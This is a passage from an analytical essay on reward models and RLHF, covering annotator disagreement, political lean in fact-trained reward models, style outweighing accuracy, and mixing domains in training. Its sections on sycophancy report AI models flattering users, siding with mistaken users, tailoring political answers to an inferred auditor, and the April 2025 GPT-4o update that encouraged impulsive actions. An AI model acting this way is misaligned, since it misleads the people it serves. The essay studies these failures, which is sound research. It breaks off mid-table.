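Some disagreements between annotators may have no single cause. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, sorts its sources into the data, the task and the annotators, and notes that they interact. For example, an ambiguous sentence can mean different things to different social groups, so the ambiguity and the group difference jointly cause the disagreement. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* adds another source, annotators who have no settled view. It compares one person's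 ratings of two prompts that mean the same thing, and treats a gap of more than 30 points as a sign that the person made up a preference on the spot. Classifying such a choice as factual, stylistic or moral makes little sense.

### A reward model trained only on facts

Imperfect sorting might still be good enough if factual comparisons affected only how a model scores facts. An experiment by Fulay, Brannon and colleagues gives reason to doubt that their effect is so limited. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), the researchers trained reward models on true and false statements and then tested them on political ones.

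The researchers started with three models from Pythia, an open family of language models. The models had 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and none had previously been trained on human preferences. The researchers trained each model separately on four datasets: facts about people and things taken from Wikipedia (FEVER), school science (SciQ), questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and about 4,000 simple truths and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini. A typical truth was that the British Museum is in London, and a typical falsehood was that the Danube is the longest river in Africa. They ran each of the 12 combinations of model and dataset five times, on different splits of the data.

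For the test, GPT-3.5 wrote 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. In one pair, the left-leaning statement was that the law should require paid family leave, and the right-leaning one was that employers should decide. The left-leaning statements got the higher average reward in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the gap was usually larger in larger models. Twelve coin tosses would give a split at least this lopsided less than 1 percent of the time, but the 12 results aren't independent, since all the models were pretrained on the same text and scored the same statements.

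Fulay and colleagues first suspected political content in the training data, so they searched the four datasets for political keywords and read the matches. About 2 percent of TruthfulQA was political, and less than 1 percent of each of the others, including 35 SciQ examples on climate change. They removed this material before training the models they report. They also had GPT-3.5 separately search 1,000 examples from each dataset, which confirmed that there was little political content, so explicit politics can't explain much of the result.

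The researchers next tested whether style could explain the political lean. If falsehoods contain "not" more often than truths do, and right-leaning statements contain it more often than left-leaning ones, a reward model could favour the left merely by penalising that word. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each dataset, using only single words and runs of two or three words. On the statements written by GPT-4 and Gemini, the classifier had the same political lean as the reward models, so style probably explains the result there. On the other three datasets, the classifier's lean had no clear relation to that of the reward models.

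This check is better at ruling out particular words than style, because a classifier that counts short phrases can't recognise a cautious or combative tone in words it has never seen, while a pretrained network can. The samples in the paper are evidence against negation as the common cue, though. Several FEVER falsehoods are negative in form, such as the claim that Usain Bolt is "incapable of competing in sports", while in TruthfulQA the true answer is often the one containing "no" or "not". A model that scored negative statements lower would therefore do better on FEVER and worse on TruthfulQA.

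Research on the internals of language models suggests the same thing. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports results from probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal state. In some early layers, probes trained on plain statements got almost every negated statement wrong, but this problem disappeared in the middle layers. A reward model normally computes its score from the last layer.

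### Three explanations

The lean may come from pretraining. Pythia learned to predict text from the Pile. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify about 175,000 of the Pile's documents. They found that 4.5 percent were left-leaning and 1.8 percent right-leaning, a ratio of 2.55 to 1. If the left-leaning documents also read more like encyclopaedias and textbooks, a network could learn to associate that style with left-leaning views. Training it to reward textbook facts would then also raise its scores for left-leaning text.

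The evidence for that last step is thin. Ceron and colleagues compared each model's positions on eight policy issues with those in its training data. The correlation was around 0.9 for most models, but 0.66 for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.93, partly because the model gave so many unusable answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) does suggest that the base model matters for values in general. A direct test would take base models with politically different pretraining data and train a reward model from each on the same facts. If the political lean changed with the base model, pretraining would be the likely source.

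Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, prefers a second explanation, that the political statements themselves have factual content. He argues that denial of climate change and vaccine efficacy is more common on the far right, so a model trained to be honest will reject those positions and look left-wing. He cites the experiment by Fulay and colleagues in support.

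Some of the test statements make factual claims. One right-leaning statement is that a universal basic income discourages work, and a left-leaning one is that investment in clean energy will create jobs. Many others only say what the government should do, and a science textbook can't settle whether paid family leave should be compulsory. The results by topic also fit poorly with Hagendorff's argument. Fulay and colleagues used a regression to estimate a general political lean and an adjustment for each topic, and the table shows the sum of the two. A negative number means that left-leaning statements got the higher reward. The two groups of models score on different scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

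| Topic | Models trained on facts | Models trained on human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 | −0.67 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 | −0.86 |
| Climate change | −0.07 | −1.37 |
| Taxation | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 | −0.48 |

If knowledge of scientific facts caused the lean, climate change should be near the top of the first column. Instead, its gap is smaller than the one for labour unions, where far less of the dispute is about settled science, and its adjustment is too small to distinguish from zero. The gap for the death penalty is in the opposite direction. The second column, for three public reward models trained on ordinary preferences, is much closer to what Hagendorff describes, but those models learned from people's opinions as well as from facts.

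The third possibility is that the test is faulty. Fulay and colleagues write that they told GPT-3.5 to keep the statements in each pair similar in style and length, but the prompt printed in their appendix contains no such instruction. The left-leaning statements may also be more typical of their side than the right-leaning ones. A small language model gave the left-leaning statements an average probability of 81 percent of being liberal, but gave the right-leaning ones only 65 percent of being conservative. The researchers found a few right-leaning statements written in a left-leaning style, such as one that defends school choice in the language of parents' freedom and values.

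Reward models can also behave quite differently when the format changes, as they did in Ghazaryan and Dönmez's moral test. The models trained on facts learned from questions and answers, so standalone political opinions were an unfamiliar format.

A different test gave a different political result. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven reward models score the possible answers to 493 questions from American opinion surveys, turned the scores into percentages, and compared these with the answers of 60 social groups. The best match was with people from the South and people with less formal education, who are not obviously left-wing groups. Yet one of the seven, UltraRM, was also among the public models that Fulay and colleagues had found to lean left. The two results may be compatible, because Elle's method measures how closely a model resembles a group, not whether it prefers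 one side's statement to the other's. If a model's scores for the possible answers are close together, the percentages come out nearly equal, and the model will match any group whose members are spread across the answers.

### Later studies of political lean

None of the 2025 and 2026 studies considered here repeats the experiment of training on facts alone, but several test chat models and support parts of the pattern. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with German parties using a popular voting-advice questionnaire and found that larger models leaned further left. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) analysed 88,110 responses from 11 models and found that models trained to follow instructions generally lean further left than those without such training. It also found that the measurements are often unstable.

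*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gives another reason to doubt such measurements. Six chat models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, leaned left on three standard instruments when the prompt didn't indicate who was asking. When the user appeared to be a conservative Republican, their answers shifted to the right, and the models that had leaned furthest left shifted the most. A chat model's measured lean may therefore partly reflect what it infers about the user. Reward models score text instead of conversing, but their scores also depend on the prompt.

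The nearest successor to the 2024 experiment is *Persona Perspectives* (2026). It trains probes on uncontroversial truths and falsehoods, and separately on uncontroversial right and wrong actions. It then applies them to 360 disputed factual claims and 300 disputed actions while the model plays a liberal or a conservative. It predicts, for example, that the claim of massive fraud in the 2020 election will register as true when the model plays a conservative and as untrue when it plays a liberal. Separating disputed facts from disputed actions is a clear improvement on the 2024 pairs, which mix the two. But the probes read a chat model's internal state, so the study can't show what factual training does to a reward model.

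The remaining evidence is one experiment on small models that were already old when it appeared. Its results by topic are evidence against a purely factual explanation, but pretraining and hidden differences of style both remain plausible. Under either explanation, training on comparisons with no political content changed how the models scored political statements. Even if a developer sorted the training data perfectly, factual comparisons could still affect how political statements are scored, as long as the same network scores both.

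### By prompt, by quality or by degree

Sorting whole prompts takes the least effort. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) uses a language model to decide whether replying to a prompt requires subjective judgment. Requests for opinions, advice or creative writing count as subjective, and requests for definitions, calculations or factual information do not. In unclear cases, the model must choose based on which type of answer would serve the user best. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) similarly picks out votes on creative and everyday prompts that don't require technical accuracy. Of these votes, 78.8 percent favoured one answer instead of declaring a tie, but the analysis found no single standard behind them.

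Neither filter separates taste from politics. Both also classify comparisons by the question, even though the annotator may have chosen for a reason unrelated to its category. "Why is the sky blue?" is a factual question, but an annotator who picked two dry sentences over a chatty half-page, when both were correct, was choosing on style. A verifier would give both answers full marks and discard her preference.

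When one kind of prompt is rare, even an accurate classifier can also be wrong about many of the prompts it assigns to that kind. Suppose one prompt in ten is contested, and a classifier is right 90 percent of the time on both contested and ordinary prompts. Out of 1,000 prompts, it correctly flags 90 of the 100 contested ones and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 others, so half the prompts it sends to the public process don't belong there. This mistake may be tolerable for a question about necklaces, but not for one about the dose of paracetamol.

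Sorting by quality within an answer handles mixed cases better, since a reference work can establish the date of the Dutch law but not which side the essay should take. Such labels also help in practice. In early experiments for Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues wrote down the criterion for each pair before a language model labelled it. This improved the labels, and the researchers could use the criteria to avoid training on pairs that conflicted with each other. A criterion written in advance sets out what the labeller should consider, but people have already made millions of comparisons without one, and a criterion added later can only be a guess at what they considered.

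A single quality can also mix facts and values. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) places labelling tasks on a spectrum. At one end, disagreement is mostly noise that better instructions would remove, and at the other it comes from people's beliefs and experience and is worth keeping. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) find a similar gradation inside language models. They trained probes on five types of truth, including empirical and ethical truth. Some of the patterns they found applied to many types, some to a few, and some to only one. Such a network treats facts and morals as partly different, but it has no clean internal division between them that a developer could use.

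Sorting by degree would mean estimating what share of each comparison is factual, stylistic and moral, instead of giving it one label. An essay against legalising assisted dying might claim that it would put pressure on disabled patients to end their lives. Evidence from countries with such laws bears on how often that happens. How much pressure would be too much is a moral question, and a fact-checker who marks the whole claim true or false answers that question too.

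## Does style outweigh accuracy in a pooled reward?

The annotator who chose the warm essay on assisted dying may not have noticed that it gave the wrong date for the Dutch law. If enough annotators miss an error, the wrong answer earns the higher reward even though nobody prefers falsehood.

### When the wrong answer wins

Suppose one answer is correct but plain and the other is wrong but polished. Each annotator notices the error with probability $q$, and then picks the correct answer. An annotator who misses it goes by presentation and picks the polished answer with probability $s$. The correct answer's share of the votes is

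$$q + (1-q)(1-s) = 1 - s(1-q),$$

which is more than half only if

$$q > 1 - \frac{1}{2s}.$$

With $s = 0.8$, the threshold is 0.375. If 40 percent of annotators notice the error, the correct answer gets 52 percent of the votes and the higher reward. If 30 percent notice, the correct answer gets 44 percent and the lower reward. Policy training magnifies the difference. With β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, the policy gives the correct answer 69 percent of the time in the first case and 8 percent in the second.

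As in the jury theorem, more votes help only above the threshold. A majority of 101 annotators picks the correct answer about 66 percent of the time when $q$ is 0.4, but only 11 percent when $q$ is 0.3.

More readers can still help if the developer asks them to report errors instead of voting. If ten people read the answer independently and each has a 30 percent chance of noticing the error, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one of them reports it. A fact-checker can then investigate that report, which a majority vote would have discarded.

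### How many errors annotators notice

A study of medical answers gives some idea of how low $q$ can be. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), medical professionals, students and AI researchers checked chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections section by section. Medical experts and fact-checkers then reviewed sections where these annotators disagreed with one another or with GPT-5. A typical annotator had caught only 21 percent of the errors that the experts confirmed and 20 percent of those that the fact-checkers confirmed.

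These figures may be somewhat too low, because the reviewers also counted faults the annotators had not been told to look for, such as missing information. The reviewers often disagreed with each other. But the annotators were at least searching for errors, which people choosing between whole answers may not do. When the same annotators rated whole answers for accuracy, most of the longer answers with a perfect average rating had an error in at least one section.

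People do better when the errors are planted in one of two similar answers. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had one model write two long factual answers to each prompt, then added errors to one. Annotators called 18 percent of the pairs ties and chose the unaltered answer in 77 percent of the rest. If those who missed the errors either called a tie or guessed, about 44 percent noticed them. At that rate, most annotators would choose a polished wrong answer over a correct one only if at least about nine in ten of those who missed the errors preferred the polished answer.

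Length alone can make a wrong answer win. In *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023), GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, varying the length, the factual errors and the quality of the English. Crowdworkers compared the versions, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo ratings, which are Bradley-Terry scores on a different scale. Answers of about 100 words with several major errors scored 1025, while correct answers of about 50 words scored 970. That gap implies that the long, wrong answers would win about 58 percent of the time. One of these wrong answers recommended treating stress with ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Experts rated the correct answers higher, at 1029 compared with 892 for the long, wrong ones.

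Errors in real conversations are usually harder to notice than Floga. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a fact-check of 50 conversations, which found 12 responses with factual claims. Nine of the 12 contained at least one error, typically a slightly wrong number or an invented book attributed to a real author. In two cases, the user had picked the option with the most errors.

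### Testing one feature of style at a time

Long answers often contain more information, so preferring them is not necessarily a bias. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to isolate five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had GPT-4o answer a question, rewrite the answer to add one feature, and then rewrite the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites separates the effect of the feature from the effect of rewriting. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

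The researchers tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the dataset for an earlier generation of Skywork models. The models scored the more structured version higher in 89.5 percent of pairs. People chose that version about as often, so the figure is less worrying than it looks. But the models scored the longer version higher in 60.1 percent of pairs, while people chose it in only 33.7 percent. The models scored the version with more jargon higher in 47.5 percent of pairs, and people chose it in 20.9 percent.

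Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of pairs. The rate was 12.6 percent for structure and over 50 percent for jargon and vagueness. For flattery it was 40.6 percent, even though models and people chose the flattering version about equally often overall. But the human majority is an unreliable standard for flattery, since the reported agreement rate implies that all three judges agreed on fewer than a quarter of the flattery pairs that had a clear winner.

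To find the source of the bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data. Annotators had chosen the structured answer 65.5 percent of the time when only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4 percent of the time when only one used jargon. Even a small imbalance can produce a strong preference in a test like this. A Bradley-Terry model that learned only the 65.5 percent split would score a structured answer 0.64 points higher, so it would prefer that answer in every pair that differed only in structure.

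The researchers then created counterexamples by taking training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and having GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, which remained the rejected one. They retrained the reward models on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature. For structure and jargon, these included some ordinary comparisons. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in preference for the feature | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
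|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent with almost no change in RewardBench scores, but the improvement is clear only for vagueness and jargon. The method trains a model to penalize a feature everywhere, so it can do harm where people like the feature, as they do with structure.

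### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is when a model agrees with or flatters users who need correcting. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to compare the answers in 15,000 helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF on 23 features. A logistic regression then predicted annotators' choices from those features with 71.3 percent accuracy. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win, but no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. A reward model trained on such choices can reward truthfulness and still score a false answer higher if agreement, confidence and tone add enough to its score.

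Optimising answers against the preference model used to train Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others. Sharma and colleagues then gave the same preference model a version of each prompt in which the user explicitly asked for the truth. When they used these scores to choose the best of many answers, the chosen answers were more truthful. This supports the argument that a pooled model can apply the right standard when the prompt states it, but most users don't think to ask for the truth.

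Agreeing with the user is often appropriate. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user than the other answer did, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

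| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The first two rows weaken the explanation that annotators simply like flattery. The last row suggests that the setting matters. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, while Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries for a study of differing values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that rewarding agreement with valid claims can still teach a model that agreement is good in general.

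More comparisons would not remove a bias that the annotators share. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief. They compare each answer $a$ that endorses the belief with each answer $c$ that corrects it, and average the log-odds that annotators prefer $a$:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{a,c}\left[\ln \frac{P(a \succ c \mid x)}{1 - P(a \succ c \mid x)}\right]$$

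If choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and $B(x)$ is positive, answers that agree with the user get a higher average reward than answers that correct the user, even with unlimited data. In the earlier example with $q = 0.3$, the wrong answer wins 56 percent of votes. If it wins by agreeing with the user, $B$ is about 0.24.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on 64 answers endorsing a false belief and 64 correcting it for each prompt. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for 30 to 40 percent of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The researchers propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer endorses a false belief. The penalty is easy to add, but a developer first has to know which beliefs are false and detect implied endorsements.

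### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves.

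The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

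OpenAI has not published the weights, but a hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a candid one, and the thumbs signal scores it 2 points above. If the two weights add up to 1, the flattering answer gets the higher total as soon as the thumbs signal has more than a third of the weight, even if the main signal is unchanged and just as accurate as before.

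OpenAI's account should worry supporters of separate scores, because the company already had separate signals and still combined them badly. But it doesn't support pooling either, because a thumbs-up already pools different judgments. A user may click it because an answer is right, funny or flattering.

The tests before release also relied partly on what users liked. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway and later called that decision wrong.

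### Better data and larger models

Defenders of pooling can reply that these faults come from poor data and small models. WorldPM relied less on style as it grew, and the best Skywork-Reward-V2 model lost only about 3 points of accuracy when the wrong answer had an attractive style. Newer tests support much of this reply, but they also show that training against one bias can create another.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including three from Skywork-Reward-V2. They paired wrong answers to school mathematics problems with correct ones, either concise or padded to almost three times the length. An older model preferred the correct answer much more often when it was padded. Several newer models preferred it less often when it was padded, apparently because they had learned in training to penalize length. Beginning a correct answer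 with "I'm not entirely sure" also reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percent.

The researchers then tested how often each model agreed with an answer the user suggested. They used only questions on which the model gave the correct answer its highest score when the user made no suggestion. The table shows the results.

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
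|---|---|---|
| Older DeBERTa model | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI, 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 24% | 96% |

The two Qwen3 models had the same reward training, so the drop from 43 to 24 percent is good evidence that a larger base model helps. Still, the best of the five models sided with a mistaken user about a quarter of the time on questions it could otherwise get right. Fein and colleagues reduced the length and hedging biases without retraining by removing a single direction from each model's internal representation. This did not work for sycophancy, because whenever it made a model agree less with mistaken users, the model also agreed less with correct ones or there were other drawbacks.

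Benchmarks differ in what they count as substance. RM-Bench uses answers known to be right or wrong. According to *Patterning in Practice*, RM-Bench presents each answer in three styles (short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with formatting) and tests all nine pairings of a right answer with a wrong one. *BiasReducer* (2026) adds Arena-StyleConflict, 1,000 real pairs in which people voted against the longer or more heavily formatted answer. Real pairs avoid the artificiality of rewritten answers, but the answer key is a human vote, so a model could score well by repeating the voters' factual mistakes.

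A few scoring errors can do a lot of damage when a developer uses the reward model to pick the best of many answers. In one example from *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a long, step-by-step solution to a mathematics problem scored higher than 99.8 percent of all the answers, although its result was wrong and it did not follow the required format.

### Would a separate accuracy score help?

A developer could ask annotators which answer is more accurate and train a separate score on their replies. But if annotators notice no more errors than before and still choose the more polished answer when they find none, $q$ and $s$ stay the same, and the same wrong answers get the higher accuracy score. A separate question helps if it makes annotators check more carefully, or if those who find no error say the answers are equally accurate instead of choosing the polished one.

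*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) gives reasons to expect only part of that benefit. Factual errors lowered overall ratings much less than refusals did, which is an argument for asking about accuracy separately. But a different group of crowdworkers, who looked specifically for factual errors, missed more of them in answers that a model had written in a confident tone. They also marked answers as less factual when the researchers paired those answers with the wrong prompt, although this did not make the statements any less true.

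Wu and Aji tested the remedy by asking judges to compare accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. The table gives the accuracy ratings for the short answers and the win rate they imply for the correct version.

| Judge | Correct | Several major errors | Implied win rate for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 963 | 955 | 51% |
| Experts | 1040 | 787 | 81% |
| GPT-4 | 1158 | 746 | 91% |

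The separate accuracy score was almost useless for the crowdworkers, but it corrected a misranking by GPT-4. When GPT-4 gave one overall judgment, it rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones (1206 to 1096). When it judged accuracy alone, it rated the short correct answers higher (1158 to 993). GPT-4 could detect many of the errors but had given length more weight in its overall judgment, whereas the crowdworkers had mostly missed the errors.

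Better checking can raise $q$. When Findeis and colleagues gave a simple GPT-4o judge a web-search tool, its accuracy on the planted errors rose from 63 to 81 percent, above the annotators' 77 percent. But with a more detailed prompt, GPT-4o scored 78 percent without search and only 80 percent with it. Where a verifier is available, a developer can avoid relying on annotators to notice errors.

Having annotators check facts would improve a pooled reward model too, which is why Skywork's annotators used search engines. Separate scores still help when annotators notice an error but forgive it, as someone might forgive the wrong date in the warm essay.

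## Does training across domains together help or hurt?

Training a reward model to check paracetamol doses may also change how it scores essays on assisted dying. In theory, unlimited comparisons would prevent this, because each answer's reward would depend only on the comparisons for its own prompt. With limited data, what the model learns in one domain affects its scores in others, which can make them better or worse.

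Developers can mix domains when they train the reward model on comparisons from many domains, and when they use one reward model to train a policy on prompts from many domains. The most carefully controlled recent experiment is about policy training.

### One reward model for chat and mathematics

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, with reinforcement learning. They varied the source of the prompts and the source of the reward separately, and every run in the table below used 5,000 prompts and the same optimiser. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from many subjects with known answers, or open-ended chat. The reward came from either a verifier that compared the final result with the known answer, or an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model that scored the whole response without access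 to the known answer.

MATH500 and AIME test mathematics, and HumanEval tests programming. In AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a judge model compares the tested model's conversational answers with those of an older GPT-4 model.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
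| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Verifier for mathematics, reward model for chat | 81.0 | 14.1 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
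| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

A model trained on chat prompts with a reward model did nearly as well on MATH500 as one trained on mathematics prompts with a verifier, scoring 79.2 against 79.8, although only 4.4 percent of the chat prompts were about mathematics. The verifier-trained model did slightly better on the harder AIME problems. Transfer from mathematics to chat was much weaker. Training on mathematics with a verifier improved conversation, but the model remained far worse at it than the chat-trained one.

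One likely reason is that Qwen3-4B-Base could already do much of the mathematics and needed only a little training to do it reliably. A shorter run on just 1,000 chat prompts raised the MATH500 score to 76.4. Chat training also increased the AIME score by half when the model had one try at each problem, but only by a tenth when it had 32 tries and needed one success. The share of MATH500 answers with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6 to 20.0 percent, so the improvement was not just tidier formatting.

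On the half-and-half mix, using a verifier for the mathematics prompts gave a higher MATH500 score than using the reward model (81.0 against 78.6) but a lower AlpacaEval score (46.5 against 54.0). The mathematics difference may be chance, because the run that used only the reward model scored 80.6 on MATH500 when Yin and colleagues repeated it. The AlpacaEval difference is too large to explain that way (the repeat scored 52.5), but the two methods scored almost the same on Arena-Hard. In the run with both rewards, the researchers divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's scale. The divisor helped set how strongly each half of the data influenced training, so a different one might have given a different balance.

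They also tried the two rewards one after the other, with a full run for each.

| First stage | Second stage | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, verifier | Chat, reward model | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Many subjects, verifier | Chat, reward model | 80.0 | 14.2 | 50.1 | 81.6 |
| Chat, reward model | Mathematics, verifier | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
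| Chat, reward model | Many subjects, verifier | 79.6 | 12.2 | 60.4 | 78.7 |

Training with the mathematics verifier first gave the best mathematics scores of any 4-billion-parameter run, and the later chat training did not undo those gains. Finishing with mathematics lowered the AlpacaEval score to 52.2, from 61.2 in the chat-only run. These models had twice as much training as those in the first table, so the 83.2 doesn't prove that a sequence is better than a mix.

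The main pattern also appeared with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The chat-trained model scored 81.0 on MATH500, compared with 82.4 for the model trained with the mathematics verifier. On AlpacaEval, it scored 63.6, compared with 35.6. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave lower conversation scores but still scored the chat-trained model much higher.

Developers who already have a strong pooled reward model can therefore use it on chat and mathematics together with little or no loss in mathematics. But this result doesn't show whether they should pool the comparisons used to train a reward model. Skywork's team had already trained its reward model on 26 million comparisons from many domains, which may be why the model rewarded sound reasoning in chat. Testing this would require repeating the chat run with a reward model trained only on chat comparisons.

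Other experiments on policies also find that training across domains helps in some cases and hurts in others. In *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), a model trained on several domains did better than one trained only on mathematics on 16 of 30 AIME problems and worse on 11, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training on other domains hurt performance in mathematics and science more than in logic and puzzles.

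### How one domain changes another

The effect of pooled training data depends on how the domains pull on the network's shared parameters. Write $g_e$ for the gradient of the loss on domain $e$, the direction in parameter space that increases that loss fastest. Training moves the parameters a small step $\eta$ against a weighted sum of all the gradients. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, give the resulting change in the loss on domain $e$ as approximately

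$$\Delta L_e \approx -\eta\Big[\lambda_e \lVert g_e\rVert^2 + \sum_{d\neq e}\lambda_d\, g_e\cdot g_d\Big],$$

where $\lambda_d$ is the weight of domain $d$ in the mix. The first term is the progress that a domain makes from its own comparisons. The second is the help or harm from the others, and its sign depends on whether the gradients point in similar or opposing directions.

Suppose two domains have gradients of length 1 and equal weights. If the gradients are unrelated, each domain makes half as much progress per step as it would alone. If their dot product is 0.5, each makes three quarters as much, and if it is −0.5, each makes a quarter as much, so both still improve. But if stylistic comparisons have nine tenths of the weight and the dot product is −0.5, the factual domain's progress is $0.1 - 0.45 = -0.35$ times what it would be alone, so its loss rises. A small domain can therefore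 get worse during training while the total loss falls.

### Early tests of mixed comparisons

Bai and colleagues produced the first detailed evidence in 2022 by varying the mix of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on mixtures of 42,000 comparisons each. Models trained on one kind alone failed on the other, probably because helpfulness comparisons favour answers that do what the user asked, while harmlessness comparisons often favour refusals.

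Mixing the two largely solved this problem, especially in larger models. But it slightly worsened calibration, which is how well a reward model's predicted probabilities match people's choices. The model trained on both kinds was slightly underconfident, while the one trained only on helpfulness was very well calibrated.

Bai and colleagues also added comparisons of summaries to the mixture. Large models trained on it did as well at judging summaries as models trained only on summaries, and did no worse on helpfulness or harmlessness. Whether pooling hurts therefore seems to depend on whether the domains reward conflicting behaviour, not on how many there are. In these tests, the standard that applied was usually clear from the prompt. When Siththaranjan and colleagues later hid which standard applied, the pooled model scored the harmful answer higher in a quarter of their test pairs.

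A year later, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, trained a separate reward model on each of five datasets and tested each model on all five. Two of the datasets were the halves of HH-RLHF, and the others covered open conversation (OASST1), long answers based on web searches (WebGPT) and summaries. Models trained on one dataset generally did worse on the others.

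They then trained one model on all five, drawing about 40,000 comparisons from each and repeating examples from the smaller sets. The table shows this model's accuracy minus that of the best single-dataset model on each test, in percentage points. The last two columns give the average calibration error, where 0.05 means predicted probabilities were off by about 5 percentage points.

| Base model | Helpful | Harmless | OASST1 | WebGPT | Summaries | Calibration error, separate | Calibration error, mixed |
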